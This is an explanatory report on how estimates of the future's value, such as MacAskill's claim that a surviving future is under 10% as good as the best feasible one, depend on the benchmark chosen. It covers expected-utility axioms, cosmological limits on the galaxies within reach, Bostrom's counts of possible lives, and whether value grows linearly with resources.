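# Feasibility assumptions in estimates of how much value the future could capture

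## Scoring a future against the best one achievable

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) asks readers to suppose that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, where surviving means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and the like. He also asks them to suppose that, if humanity does survive, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. He says both suppositions are close to his own views. The 80% is an ordinary probability, but the 10% is harder to interpret because it depends on what the best feasible futures would be.

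The estimate belongs to a debate within longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe as roughly the view that improving the long-term future, over thousands or even millions of years, is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend the stronger claim that, in many situations, the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. They argue from the enormous number of people who could live in the future and from the premise that when something happens does not affect how much it matters. Many longtermists have concluded that the priority is to prevent catastrophes. MacAskill asks how much there is still to gain if we avoid catastrophe, so he needs a measure of how far a surviving civilisation falls short of the best achievable future.

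### The scale

Scoring a future as a percentage requires two fixed points. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), the next essay in the same series, puts extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. It defines the best feasible future by a percentile, so that future is extremely good but not the best one imaginable. Other authors place different futures at 1. In this report, "benchmark" means whichever future an author places at 1.

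Every other future gets its number from a gamble. Take some future X that is better than extinction and worse than the benchmark, and compare a guarantee of X with a lottery that yields the benchmark with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. When p is nearly 1, the lottery is almost as good as the benchmark, so it beats X. When p is nearly 0, X wins. Somewhere in between is a p at which the guarantee and the lottery are exactly as good as each other, and that p is the value of X. Writing B for the benchmark, E for extinction and ~ for "exactly as good as":

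v(X) = p if and only if X ~ (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E)

Moorhouse and MacAskill's usual test case is what they call common-sense utopia: a hundred billion people at a time, living on Earth or beyond if they choose, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They report a strong gut preference for the utopia. Anyone who trusts that feeling is committed to scoring the utopia above 0.1. Their exact score for it is the chance of a best-case future at which they would find the gamble as good as the utopia. For example, someone who is indifferent when that chance is 80% gives the utopia a score of 0.8,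 so only a fifth of the achievable value lies beyond it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a very different conclusion from hers. They think the gut feeling is wrong, but they admit that rejecting it is hard. If they are right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that look truly wonderful. The definition also makes MacAskill's 10% a stronger claim than it sounds. If the prospect facing a surviving humanity scores less than 0.1, then a nine-in-ten chance of extinction, with a one-in-ten chance of the benchmark, would be better than that prospect. Many people who agree that we will probably miss most of the possible value might not accept this implication.

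The wording "hope for" is deliberate. The score measures which prospect is better, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone can think a gamble better and also think it wrong to take, perhaps because it is wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf. Moorhouse repeats in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right plan. The same distinction appears throughout the longtermist literature. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, separates an axiological version of strong longtermism, about the value of our actions, from a deontic version, about what we should do, and a score of 0.1 is only an axiological claim.

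Nobody can picture the best future on offer in the gamble. MacAskill himself advises proceeding as if we knew next to nothing about what the best achievable futures would contain. We have a fairly detailed description of common-sense utopia and almost none of the alternative, which is some reason to distrust the intuition in favour of common-sense utopia. It is also a reason to distrust a confident low number, since whoever produces one knows just as little about the best futures and must be getting the number from a theory about how value works.

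The bottom of the scale also needs to be defined carefully. A reader of the forum summary objected that extinction could be violent and horrible, which would be worse than nothing, or could come gently after a billion pleasant years, which would be much better than nothing. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that a value of exactly zero would require a very specific outcome. The summary refers to extinction "in a few hundred years". A few centuries hardly matter when the benchmark spans galaxies and aeons, but they do matter when it is modest. If ten thousand good years on Earth were scored as 1, three hundred good years before extinction would score about 0.03.

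A future's score also depends on which species go extinct. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement to the series published by the research organisation Forethought, sets zero at the extinction of all Earth-originating life and measures value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. On that definition, a future in which every human dies need not score 0, because another species might develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years left to it. The supplement rates this as more likely than not.

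Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. A future scores −1 if a 50–50 gamble between it and the benchmark is exactly as good as extinction. A future better than the benchmark scores more than 1, which can happen whenever the benchmark is not the maximum.

### What the ranking has to be like

None of this works unless the ranking of futures is fairly well behaved. The technical part of Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adopts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard basis of expected utility theory. That theory usually concerns one person's preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to an impartial ranking of prospects by how good they are, a prospect being a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The axioms are these:

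- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of the same third prospect into both leaves A's mixture ahead.

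Continuity guarantees that the p in the definition exists. Independence allows scores to be averaged. Without it, an even chance of a future scoring 0.2 or one scoring 0.6 need not be worth 0.4, so the expected value of the future is not a meaningful quantity. With all four axioms, choosing what scores 0 and what scores 1 determines every other score, much as the freezing and boiling points of water determine the Celsius scale.

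Reasonable people reject some of these. Completeness is probably the easiest to dispute, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call it a very substantive assumption. Someone might hold that a small population of long, deep lives and a vast population of brief, blissful ones are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. She might say that a 20% chance of the vast population is clearly worse than the small one and a 60% chance is clearly better, but have no verdict on the chances in between. Her view then gives the small population a range of scores, while the scale requires a single score. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a result by the philosopher Erik Carlson that certain incomplete views still permit measurement on a ratio scale.

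Continuity fails for anyone who thinks that no risk of extinction, however small, is worth taking when a decent future is guaranteed. That person prefers common-sense utopia to every lottery with p below 1, so no value of p makes them indifferent between the two.

Risk aversion also affects scores from the gamble method. PhilPapers lists work by Buchak (2023) and Pettigrew (2024) on longtermism under views that allow for it. In Lara Buchak's theory, which gives up independence, a risk-averse evaluator gives a chance p of the better outcome a weight smaller than p. Suppose the weight is p². Someone who places common-sense utopia 9% of the way from extinction to the benchmark will then be indifferent between that utopia and a gamble with a 0.3 chance of the benchmark and extinction otherwise, because 0.3² = 0.09. The gamble method therefore returns a score of 0.3. This score reflects both how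 good the future is and how much the evaluator dislikes gambling, and it is too high for futures that are guaranteed.

Finally, a radical non-consequentialist may reject impartial goodness altogether, holding that there are duties, rights and persons, but that no whole future is better than another. In a footnote to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill replies that any plausible view of this sort will need a stand-in for the good, if only to make sense of the claim that a trillion tortured people is a worse future than a billion somewhat unhappy ones. He is probably right. But ranking those two futures requires only an ordering of extreme cases, and a claim like "less than 10% as good" requires far more than an ordering.

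### The fraction

MacAskill's 10% is not the score of any particular future. Nobody knows which future is coming, so the quantity he estimates is an average over the possible ones, each counted in proportion to its probability, given that humanity survives. The supplement calls this quantity Flourishing, or F, and writes it as

F = f / f*

where f is the expected value of the future and f* is the value of a best feasible future. On a scale that already puts f* at 1 the division does nothing. It is worth writing out anyway, because it shows that F can be low for two unrelated reasons: the future we expect is poor, or the future we compare it with is magnificent. Hold f at 10 units. With a benchmark of 100 units F is 10%, and with a benchmark of 20 units it is 50%, though nothing about the expected future has changed.

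That arithmetic is right if the smaller benchmark is just a different yardstick. It can go wrong if the author shrinks the benchmark because the better futures cannot happen, since those futures must then be removed from the average too. Suppose first that every future open to a surviving humanity is worth 0.1 on the original scale. If we learn that nothing above 0.2 is achievable, f stays at 0.1 and F rises from 10% to 50%. Now suppose instead that a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of reaching the benchmark and otherwise gets nothing. F is again 10%. But if nothing above 0.2 is achievable, that 10% chance yields 0.2 instead of 1, so f drops from 0.1 to 0.02 and F remains 0.02 / 0.2, or 10%.

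How much a published fraction changes with the benchmark depends on the spread of futures behind it, which a single percentage doesn't show. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) against treating likely futures as either close to worthless or close to the best. If they are right, the real situation is closer to the case where the benchmark matters a great deal.

The zero point also affects the fraction. The supplement considers the possibility that aliens would use some of the same resources if Earth's civilisation never spread. Earth-originating life would then make less of a difference to the universe, and the supplement's simplified model subtracts the same amount from both f and f*. For illustration, subtracting 0.02 from each lowers the fraction from 0.1 / 1, or 10%, to 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%.

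### What fixes the benchmark

The term "best feasible" does not specify what makes a future feasible. An author's answer to that question, stated or not, is a feasibility assumption. Three kinds of consideration can determine it.

One way to set the benchmark is by physical limits. If value grows in proportion to resources and the benchmark uses everything within physical reach, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 20 billion galaxies, then an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way scores one 20-billionth.

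The best achievable future can also be defined as the best one that institutions and people's motives could plausibly deliver. Under this definition, an author might give a score of 1 to a future in which only some people care about doing what is best, and they get much of what they want by bargaining with everyone else.

Ideal reflection is a hypothetical process of learning and reasoning under good conditions. MacAskill suggests that readers who doubt there are objective moral facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after such a process. The benchmark then becomes the achievable future those preferences rank highest, even if nobody alive today would choose it.

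Physics and institutions determine which futures are candidates, and reflection determines how to rank them. A benchmark requires both candidates and a ranking, so most benchmarks draw on more than one of these sources, often implicitly. Two people could agree on everything that will happen and still report fractions that differ by a factor of billions, because one used the reachable galaxies as the benchmark and the other used a well-governed Earth.

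A low fraction is therefore a poor guide to what a future would be like to live in. Moorhouse calls this a "missing mood" in the framing. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be vastly better than the world today, with real joy and freedom, even though the fraction makes it sound barren.

### Eutopia and mostly-great futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *eutopia*, or near-best future, as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* as one with at least 50%. They take the prefix "eu-" from the Greek for "good" or "well", to avoid the suggestion of perfection in "utopia". They say the 50% line has no special significance, since going from 10% to 20% adds as much value as going from 45% to 55%, or from 90% to 100%. They use the thresholds only because it is useful to ask how many futures clear them.

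The answer to that question does not determine F. If every future open to a surviving humanity scored 0.49, no future would be mostly great and F would be 49%. If one future in ten scored 1 and the rest scored 0, a tenth of futures would be eutopias and F would be 10%. Mostly-great futures can therefore be rare or absent even if the expected value of the future is far higher than MacAskill's estimate.

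## How much of the universe is counted as within reach

The 20 billion galaxies in Moorhouse and MacAskill's physical benchmark match a count by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Other writers have carried the calculation on from galaxies to stars, energy, computers and finally lives. Longtermists call the matter, energy and time that such a civilisation could ever use the *cosmic endowment*. In outline, its size is

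lives = galaxies reached × stars per galaxy × energy per star × lives per unit of energy

where "energy per star" means everything a star yields while it lasts. Anyone who scores futures against the endowment has to pick a value for each of these terms, and some of the choices change the answer by a factor of 10²⁰ or more.

### Why expansion sets a limit

Ord uses ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, which is still unexplained, keeps a constant density as space expands. This makes the expansion accelerate, and distances between galaxy groups eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the other 54 members of its Local Group together, but every galaxy outside the group recedes, so the distance to be crossed by a probe sent to one keeps growing while it travels.

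Cosmologists handle this with the scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. Light covers a distance c·dt in a short time dt. Measured on today's map of the galaxies, that progress is only c·dt/a(t), because the map has stretched by a factor of a(t). The total progress that light can make from now on is therefore

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future

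Since a(t) grows exponentially in the long run, each later stretch of time adds less distance than the one before, and the total converges to about 16.5 billion light years, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … converges to 2. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls this distance the event horizon, and Ord calls the region inside it the *affectable universe*.

The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, but we can still affect less than 5% of the galaxies in it. The exact boundary of the affectable region depends slightly on the measured constants. Ord places it at a redshift of 1.8 (redshift is the stretching of light from receding galaxies), while *A Map of the Universe* puts it at 1.69.

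Ord estimates the number of galaxies in the affectable universe by multiplying its volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. He gets about 17.5 billion and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, much of which is about what counts as a galaxy. His density comes from the research behind *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications* (2016), which is best known for finding at least two trillion galaxies in the visible universe. Ord gets only 400 billion for the same region because the larger figure counts distant galaxies as they were long ago, before many of them merged. Including small, faint galaxies could raise the count again, but the average galaxy would then be smaller and fainter. Stars might be a better unit, but Ord can only place their number in the affectable universe between 10²¹ and 10²³.

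Delaying departure reduces the number of reachable galaxies only slowly. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or roughly one in five billion of those now reachable. A delay of ten million years puts about 0.2% of them out of reach, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group remains reachable. A benchmark based on the affectable universe is therefore nearly the same whether settlement starts this century or in a million years, leaving aside the chance that humanity does not survive to start it.

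### How fast the probes travel

The affectable universe is the region that light sent today could reach, but settlers would travel in slower spacecraft. A craft that maintains a constant fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) derives this rule from the integral for light's reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the craft can reach f³ of the galaxies that light can. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation can reach a thousandth of them, and at half light speed it can reach an eighth, or about 2.2 billion.

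That rule is generous, because the craft has to maintain its speed, and anything that coasts loses momentum as the universe expands. Ord suggests breaking the journey into shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each. A probe that accelerates only once could lose up to half its range, and therefore up to seven-eighths of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if we assume, for illustration, that space is already expanding exponentially. The momentum of a coasting probe falls in proportion to 1/a. Adding up its progress over all future time gives

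distance reached ÷ distance light reaches = (γ − 1) / (γβ), with γ = 1/√(1 − β²)

where β is the launch speed as a fraction of light speed. For β = 0.5 the ratio is 0.27, and its cube is 0.019, so the probe reaches about 2% of the affectable galaxies, where the constant-speed rule gives 12.5%.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published the best-known counts by probe speed in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). The table compares them with the constant-speed rule and the coasting illustration, both applied to Ord's unrounded 17.5 billion.

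| Launch speed | Constant speed | Coasting (illustration) | Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2.2 billion | 0.34 billion | 0.116 billion |
| 80% | 9.0 billion | 2.2 billion | 0.76 billion |
| 99% | 17 billion | 11 billion | 4.1 billion |

Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are about 35% of the coasting figures at all three speeds. This steady ratio suggests that they assumed coasting probes and roughly a third as many galaxies per unit volume as Ord did. Whatever the explanation, two careful counts for half light speed differ by a factor of nearly twenty, and the difference doesn't involve a disagreement about values.

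A benchmark might also require the parts of a civilisation to stay in contact. Someone who imagines the best future as one society, sharing discoveries or working on a common project, can count only the galaxies from which a signal could still return to Earth. Even at the speed of light, that limit is 8.2 billion light years away, half as far as settlers could reach, and the region within it contains about 2 billion galaxies.

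### If dark energy is changing

All these counts depend on dark energy staying constant. ΛCDM sets w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, at exactly −1. Ord describes how other values would change what is within reach. If w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the number of affectable galaxies stays finite. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so a civilisation has only a finite time to act. If w is above −1/3, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears.

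When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported evidence that w has changed over time. When the team combined its map with data from the cosmic microwave background and supernovae, the results favoured changing dark energy over a constant at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the set of supernovae. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery.

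DESI's analysis describes the change with the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

One of the combined fits gives w₀ of about −0.75 and wₐ of about −0.86. If we put future values of a into the formula, as an illustration, w rises past −1/3 when distances have grown by about 50% and keeps rising. Taken literally, this means dark energy would thin out, the acceleration would stop, and no galaxy would be permanently out of reach, so the 20-billion-galaxy limit would not apply.

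It would be a mistake to take it literally, though, because the team chose the formula for its simple description of the past expansion, and other formulas that fit the past about as well can behave quite differently later. The 2025 result makes 20 billion less secure as a physical maximum but doesn't supply another number. Unlimited reach also wouldn't necessarily mean unlimited resources. Ord points out that physicists widely suspect most matter will eventually decay, so a traveller who arrives late enough would find a few stray particles that take more energy to collect than they contain. In a large enough universe, the traveller would also run into other civilisations.

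### From stars to lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's three estimates of how many lives the endowment could support are the most influential. Their totals are easy to confuse because they cover different regions and lengths of time.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own, which he estimates has about 10¹³ stars. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster can support 10²³. If people instead run as software, he assumes 10⁴² computing operations per second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each mind, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. He describes 10³⁸ as the number of lives lost for every century that settlement is delayed. This figure is the population at one time, with each life lasting about a century, so the total over the life of the stars would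 be far larger.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) starts with Earth. If the planet holds a billion people for a billion years and each lives a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives. Pablo, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, runs a similar calculation with the population near its present level, which brings the total closer to 10¹⁷. For the accessible universe, the 2013 paper gives at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² century-long lives, and at least 10⁵⁴ years of life for emulated minds, or 10⁵² century-long lives.

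The largest totals come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *nick bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom estimates that self-replicating probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99% of it. He then assumes that a tenth of the stars have a planet that is habitable or could become so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, which gives about 10³⁵ lives. The total rises to perhaps 10⁴³ if settlers build rotating cylinders to live in instead of relying on planetary surfaces, and to at least 10⁵⁸ with digital minds.

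| | Virgo Supercluster, per century (2003) | Accessible universe, all time (2013) | Accessible universe, all time (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only | – | 10¹⁶ | – |
| Biological people in space | 10²³ | 10³² | 10³⁵ |
| People in built habitats | – | – | 10⁴³ |
| Digital minds | 10³⁸ | 10⁵² | 10⁵⁸ |

The increase from 10¹⁶ to 10³⁵ lives comes entirely from settling space, not from people living longer or better than they might on Earth. The 2014 calculation gives each habitable planet the same population and lifespan that the 2013 paper gives Earth, so each planet also yields 10¹⁶ lives. The extra factor of 10¹⁹ is the number of planets.

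The next increase, from 10³⁵ to 10⁴³, comes from people building their own living space, not from reaching more stars. This lets them use much more of each solar system's matter and sunlight, nearly all of which goes unused when people depend on natural planets.

Counting digital minds instead of biological people raises the figure by a factor of 10²³, because several assumptions change together. Bostrom now uses every star instead of one in ten, and lets each run for 10¹⁸ seconds, about 30 billion years, instead of one billion years. Those changes multiply the total by around 300. The remaining factor of about 10²⁰ comes from the number of minds a star can support at once. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, gathers about 10²⁶ watts, which Bostrom estimates could power 10⁴⁷ operations per second. He allows 10¹⁸ operations per second for an emulated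 brain, so one star runs 10²⁹ minds, compared with 10⁹ people on a planet. The book's total is 10⁸⁵ operations, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to it, equates with 10⁵⁸ emulated lives.

Assuming that digital minds are possible, and that their lives count as much as human lives, raises the estimate more than assuming that every reachable galaxy is settled. If software cannot be conscious, the total falls from 10⁵⁸ to at most 10⁴³, however fast the probes are. Halving the probes' speed reduces Bostrom's number of stars by a factor of about 33.

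Bostrom offers all of these figures as lower bounds, and in *Astronomical Waste* he remarks that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. That is reasonable for his purpose of showing how much is at stake in avoiding catastrophe, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the numbers as a benchmark. If a thousand times as many lives are achievable, the argument that the stakes are huge gets stronger, but every score measured against the lower bound is a thousand times too high.

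### Usable energy and the cost of computing

Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives. Matter that falls into a black hole through the disc around it gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that fed its stars to black holes might get more than fifty times as much energy from them as it would from starlight. Ord notes that this would take some engineering, and warns that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either of them. Estimates of how much of the reachable matter we could harness could therefore be far too high or far too low.

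How much computation a given amount of energy buys depends on temperature. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. The Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts could therefore power about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, very close to the figure Bostrom uses for a Dyson sphere. His digital total is roughly what near-perfect computers could achieve at room temperature if they ran on sunlight.

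Computers could do more with the same energy if they ran colder. The cosmic background radiation, the faint heat left over from the Big Bang, is now at 2.7 K and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ K. If the energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion, a civilisation that stored its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), by Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, proposes this wait and calls it *aestivation*, after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather. It suggests that we may see no aliens because they are saving their energy for a colder universe. A 10³⁰-fold increase would raise Bostrom's total from 10⁵⁸ lives to 10⁸⁸.

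Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the argument for waiting in a 2019 comment. Erasing a bit means moving disorder, or entropy, out of the computer and into something else. The argument assumes that the only place to put the entropy is the cosmic background, where the energy needed per bit does depend on temperature. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state. A computer can transfer its entropy to that matter, using up one bit of order for each bit it erases. This ratio will be the same in a trillion years, so there is no gain from waiting.

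According to their reply, the limit is set by stored order rather than stored energy. This removes the reason for multiplying a benchmark by 10³⁰ on the grounds that our descendants could wait for the universe to cool, though it does not show that the endowment is small. Ord, who mentions the dispute only in a footnote, presents the cold-universe figure as an upper bound. He adds that a very cold computer would have to run extremely slowly, because each erasure warms it, and that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures.

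Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so it does not set a firm limit on how much thought is possible. A reversible computer, which keeps enough of a record to run each step backwards, can in principle avoid most of that energy use. To be cautious, Bostrom leaves reversible computing out of his estimate of 10⁸⁵ operations. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a much higher bound, 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations, from the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman. Two authors who both claimed to use "the physical limit" could therefore disagree by a factor of 10³⁵, even if they agreed on ethics.

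### Other civilisations

*Superintelligence* assumes for its digital total that the observable universe contains no extraterrestrial civilisations. Bostrom had raised the issue in a 2003 footnote explaining why he considered only one supercluster. He wrote that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it before we arrive.

Ord calculates that a civilisation starting now could compete with ours for some galaxies if it is within 33 billion light years of us, twice the radius of the affectable universe. A civilisation that started earlier could compete from even further away.

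In principle, a thorough search for expanding civilisations that found nothing would put a limit on how often they arise. The physicist S. Jay Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) works out where and when such a civilisation would have to arise for us to see it, assuming that we can examine galaxies out to a given distance. Expansion makes a civilisation easier to detect, because one that arose beyond that distance could, if it started early enough, have spread into galaxies that we can examine.

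However, fast expansion also gives us little warning. Light from the start of an expansion leaves at the same moment as the settlers. Settlers travelling at half light speed have already covered half the distance to us when that light arrives, and those travelling at nearly light speed arrive just after it. Seeing no sign of expansion is therefore good evidence against slow expanders but much weaker evidence against fast ones, the rivals that would take the most territory.

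Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson tried to estimate how much of the universe other civilisations would leave for us in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so if advanced life could arise around them, humanity has appeared surprisingly early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations, which Hanson calls "grabby", will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones to arise. On their model, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity gets a share of that size, its endowment is about 700 to 200,000 times smaller than Ord's affectable universe. When one of the LessWrong commenters raised Hanson's theory, another replied, "Sure, divide by 1000 or something",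 which is within this range but near the optimistic end.

The argument is speculative. It depends on treating our date as a clue that needs explaining, and it is much weaker if long-lived stars are bad places for life. But it shows that the number of galaxies physically within reach can be a very poor guide to the number anyone could get.

### Scoring one flourishing galaxy

Suppose that humanity fills the Milky Way with an ideal society and never leaves. Suppose also, for simplicity, that value is proportional to the number of galaxies (many moral views reject this) and that every galaxy in the benchmark is as well run as this one. The society's score is then one divided by the number of galaxies in the benchmark.

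| Benchmark | Galaxies | Score of the Milky Way society |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way alone | 1 | 1 |
| A share among grabby civilisations | 100,000 to 30 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 30 million |
| Half light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg | 116 million | 1 in 116 million |
| Half light speed, constant-speed rule | 2.2 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg | 4.1 billion | 1 in 4.1 billion |
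| 99% of light speed, constant-speed rule | 17 billion | 1 in 17 billion |
| Affectable universe, rounded | 20 billion | 1 in 20 billion |

This society counts as a eutopia only under the first benchmark. Under every other benchmark, it falls short of even the mostly-great threshold by a factor of at least 50,000, although its people's lives are the same in each case.

The last row is the score that Moorhouse and MacAskill give in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, on the condition that the other galaxies would not otherwise be used for extremely good ends. If an alien civilisation as admirable as ours would settle them anyway, humanity loses very little by leaving them alone.

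The score also depends on the unit. Counting galaxies treats the Milky Way as average, although it is a large galaxy. Ord also compares civilisations by the starlight they could capture, and on that measure the affectable universe amounts to about a billion Milky Ways. The same society then scores one in a billion, twenty times higher than in the last row.

A civilisation that settled all 116 million galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's count for half light speed, and ran every one of them perfectly, would score only 0.006 against the benchmark of 20 billion galaxies. That score reflects a real loss if faster travel is possible, but if no probe can exceed half light speed, the missing 99.4% was never available to the civilisation.

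## How resources are converted into value

Those galaxy scores all assume that twice as many well-run galaxies are worth twice as much. Physics limits how much matter and energy a civilisation can use, but we also need a rule that assigns value to those resources to estimate how much good comes of using them. The choice of rule can matter more than the quantity of resources. If value stopped growing once a flourishing society had filled one star system, other galaxies would add nothing to the benchmark, however many were within reach.

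Common-sense utopia is a useful test case because it is wonderful but needs few resources. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a world where people are happy, free and at peace, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, and Earth is a natural paradise again. All of this could fit around one star. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of reachable star systems at roughly 10²², so the utopia needs about one part in 10²² of the cosmic endowment.

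Someone who cares mainly that people can live the lives they want might consider this utopia at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that position "easygoing liberalism". More generally, a moral view is *easygoing* if many likely futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if few do. They make this more precise by imagining that humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions (less than 1%, say). Fussiness therefore depends partly on ethics and partly on a judgement about which futures are likely.

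### Linear views

On a linear view, the greatest attainable value grows in proportion to the available resources. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. Such views are separable at large scales, meaning that each large parcel of resources contributes its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere. A future's score is then a product:

score = share of resources used × (average value per unit ÷ best possible value per unit)

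*Value-efficiency* is value per unit of resource. A civilisation that uses 70% of the endowment at 70% of the best possible efficiency scores 0.49, just short of "mostly great". Common-sense utopia can score at most about 10⁻²², even if its inhabitants use their one star system perfectly.

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical.

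Some views fall between linear views and those that put a ceiling on value. Suppose that value grows with the logarithm of one plus the number of flourishing star systems, so that, beyond the first few, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Common-sense utopia then scores about 0.01. An ideal Milky Way, with roughly 10¹¹ star systems, scores about 0.5, compared with one in 20 billion on a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because they find them less plausible and fussier than bounded views. They may be right, but a logarithmic view is still far less fussy about scale than a linear one.

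### How much better are the best uses?

On a linear view, a future that fills every reachable galaxy with happy people might still not be mostly great. Some particular arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resource, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical arrangement "valorium". If nearly everything else yields less than half as much value per unit, a civilisation that makes something merely good everywhere will not achieve a mostly great future.

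Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely because they expect the distribution of value-efficiency to be *fat-tailed*, meaning that a small share of uses are far better than the rest. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes all follow this pattern. They add that anyone unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should still expect one, because averaging over the possibilities preserves the extreme values.

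A fat tail can also arise if the things that make a future good multiply together. In a simple model, a future's value is the product of five independent qualities, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each quality averages 0.5, but the product averages only 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. A society of happy, free clones would score badly in this model if diversity matters. The result depends heavily on multiplying the qualities, because if they were added, the typical future would get about half the maximum.

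The most direct evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating, but point out that the two had very similar brains and quite different minds might be capable of much more.

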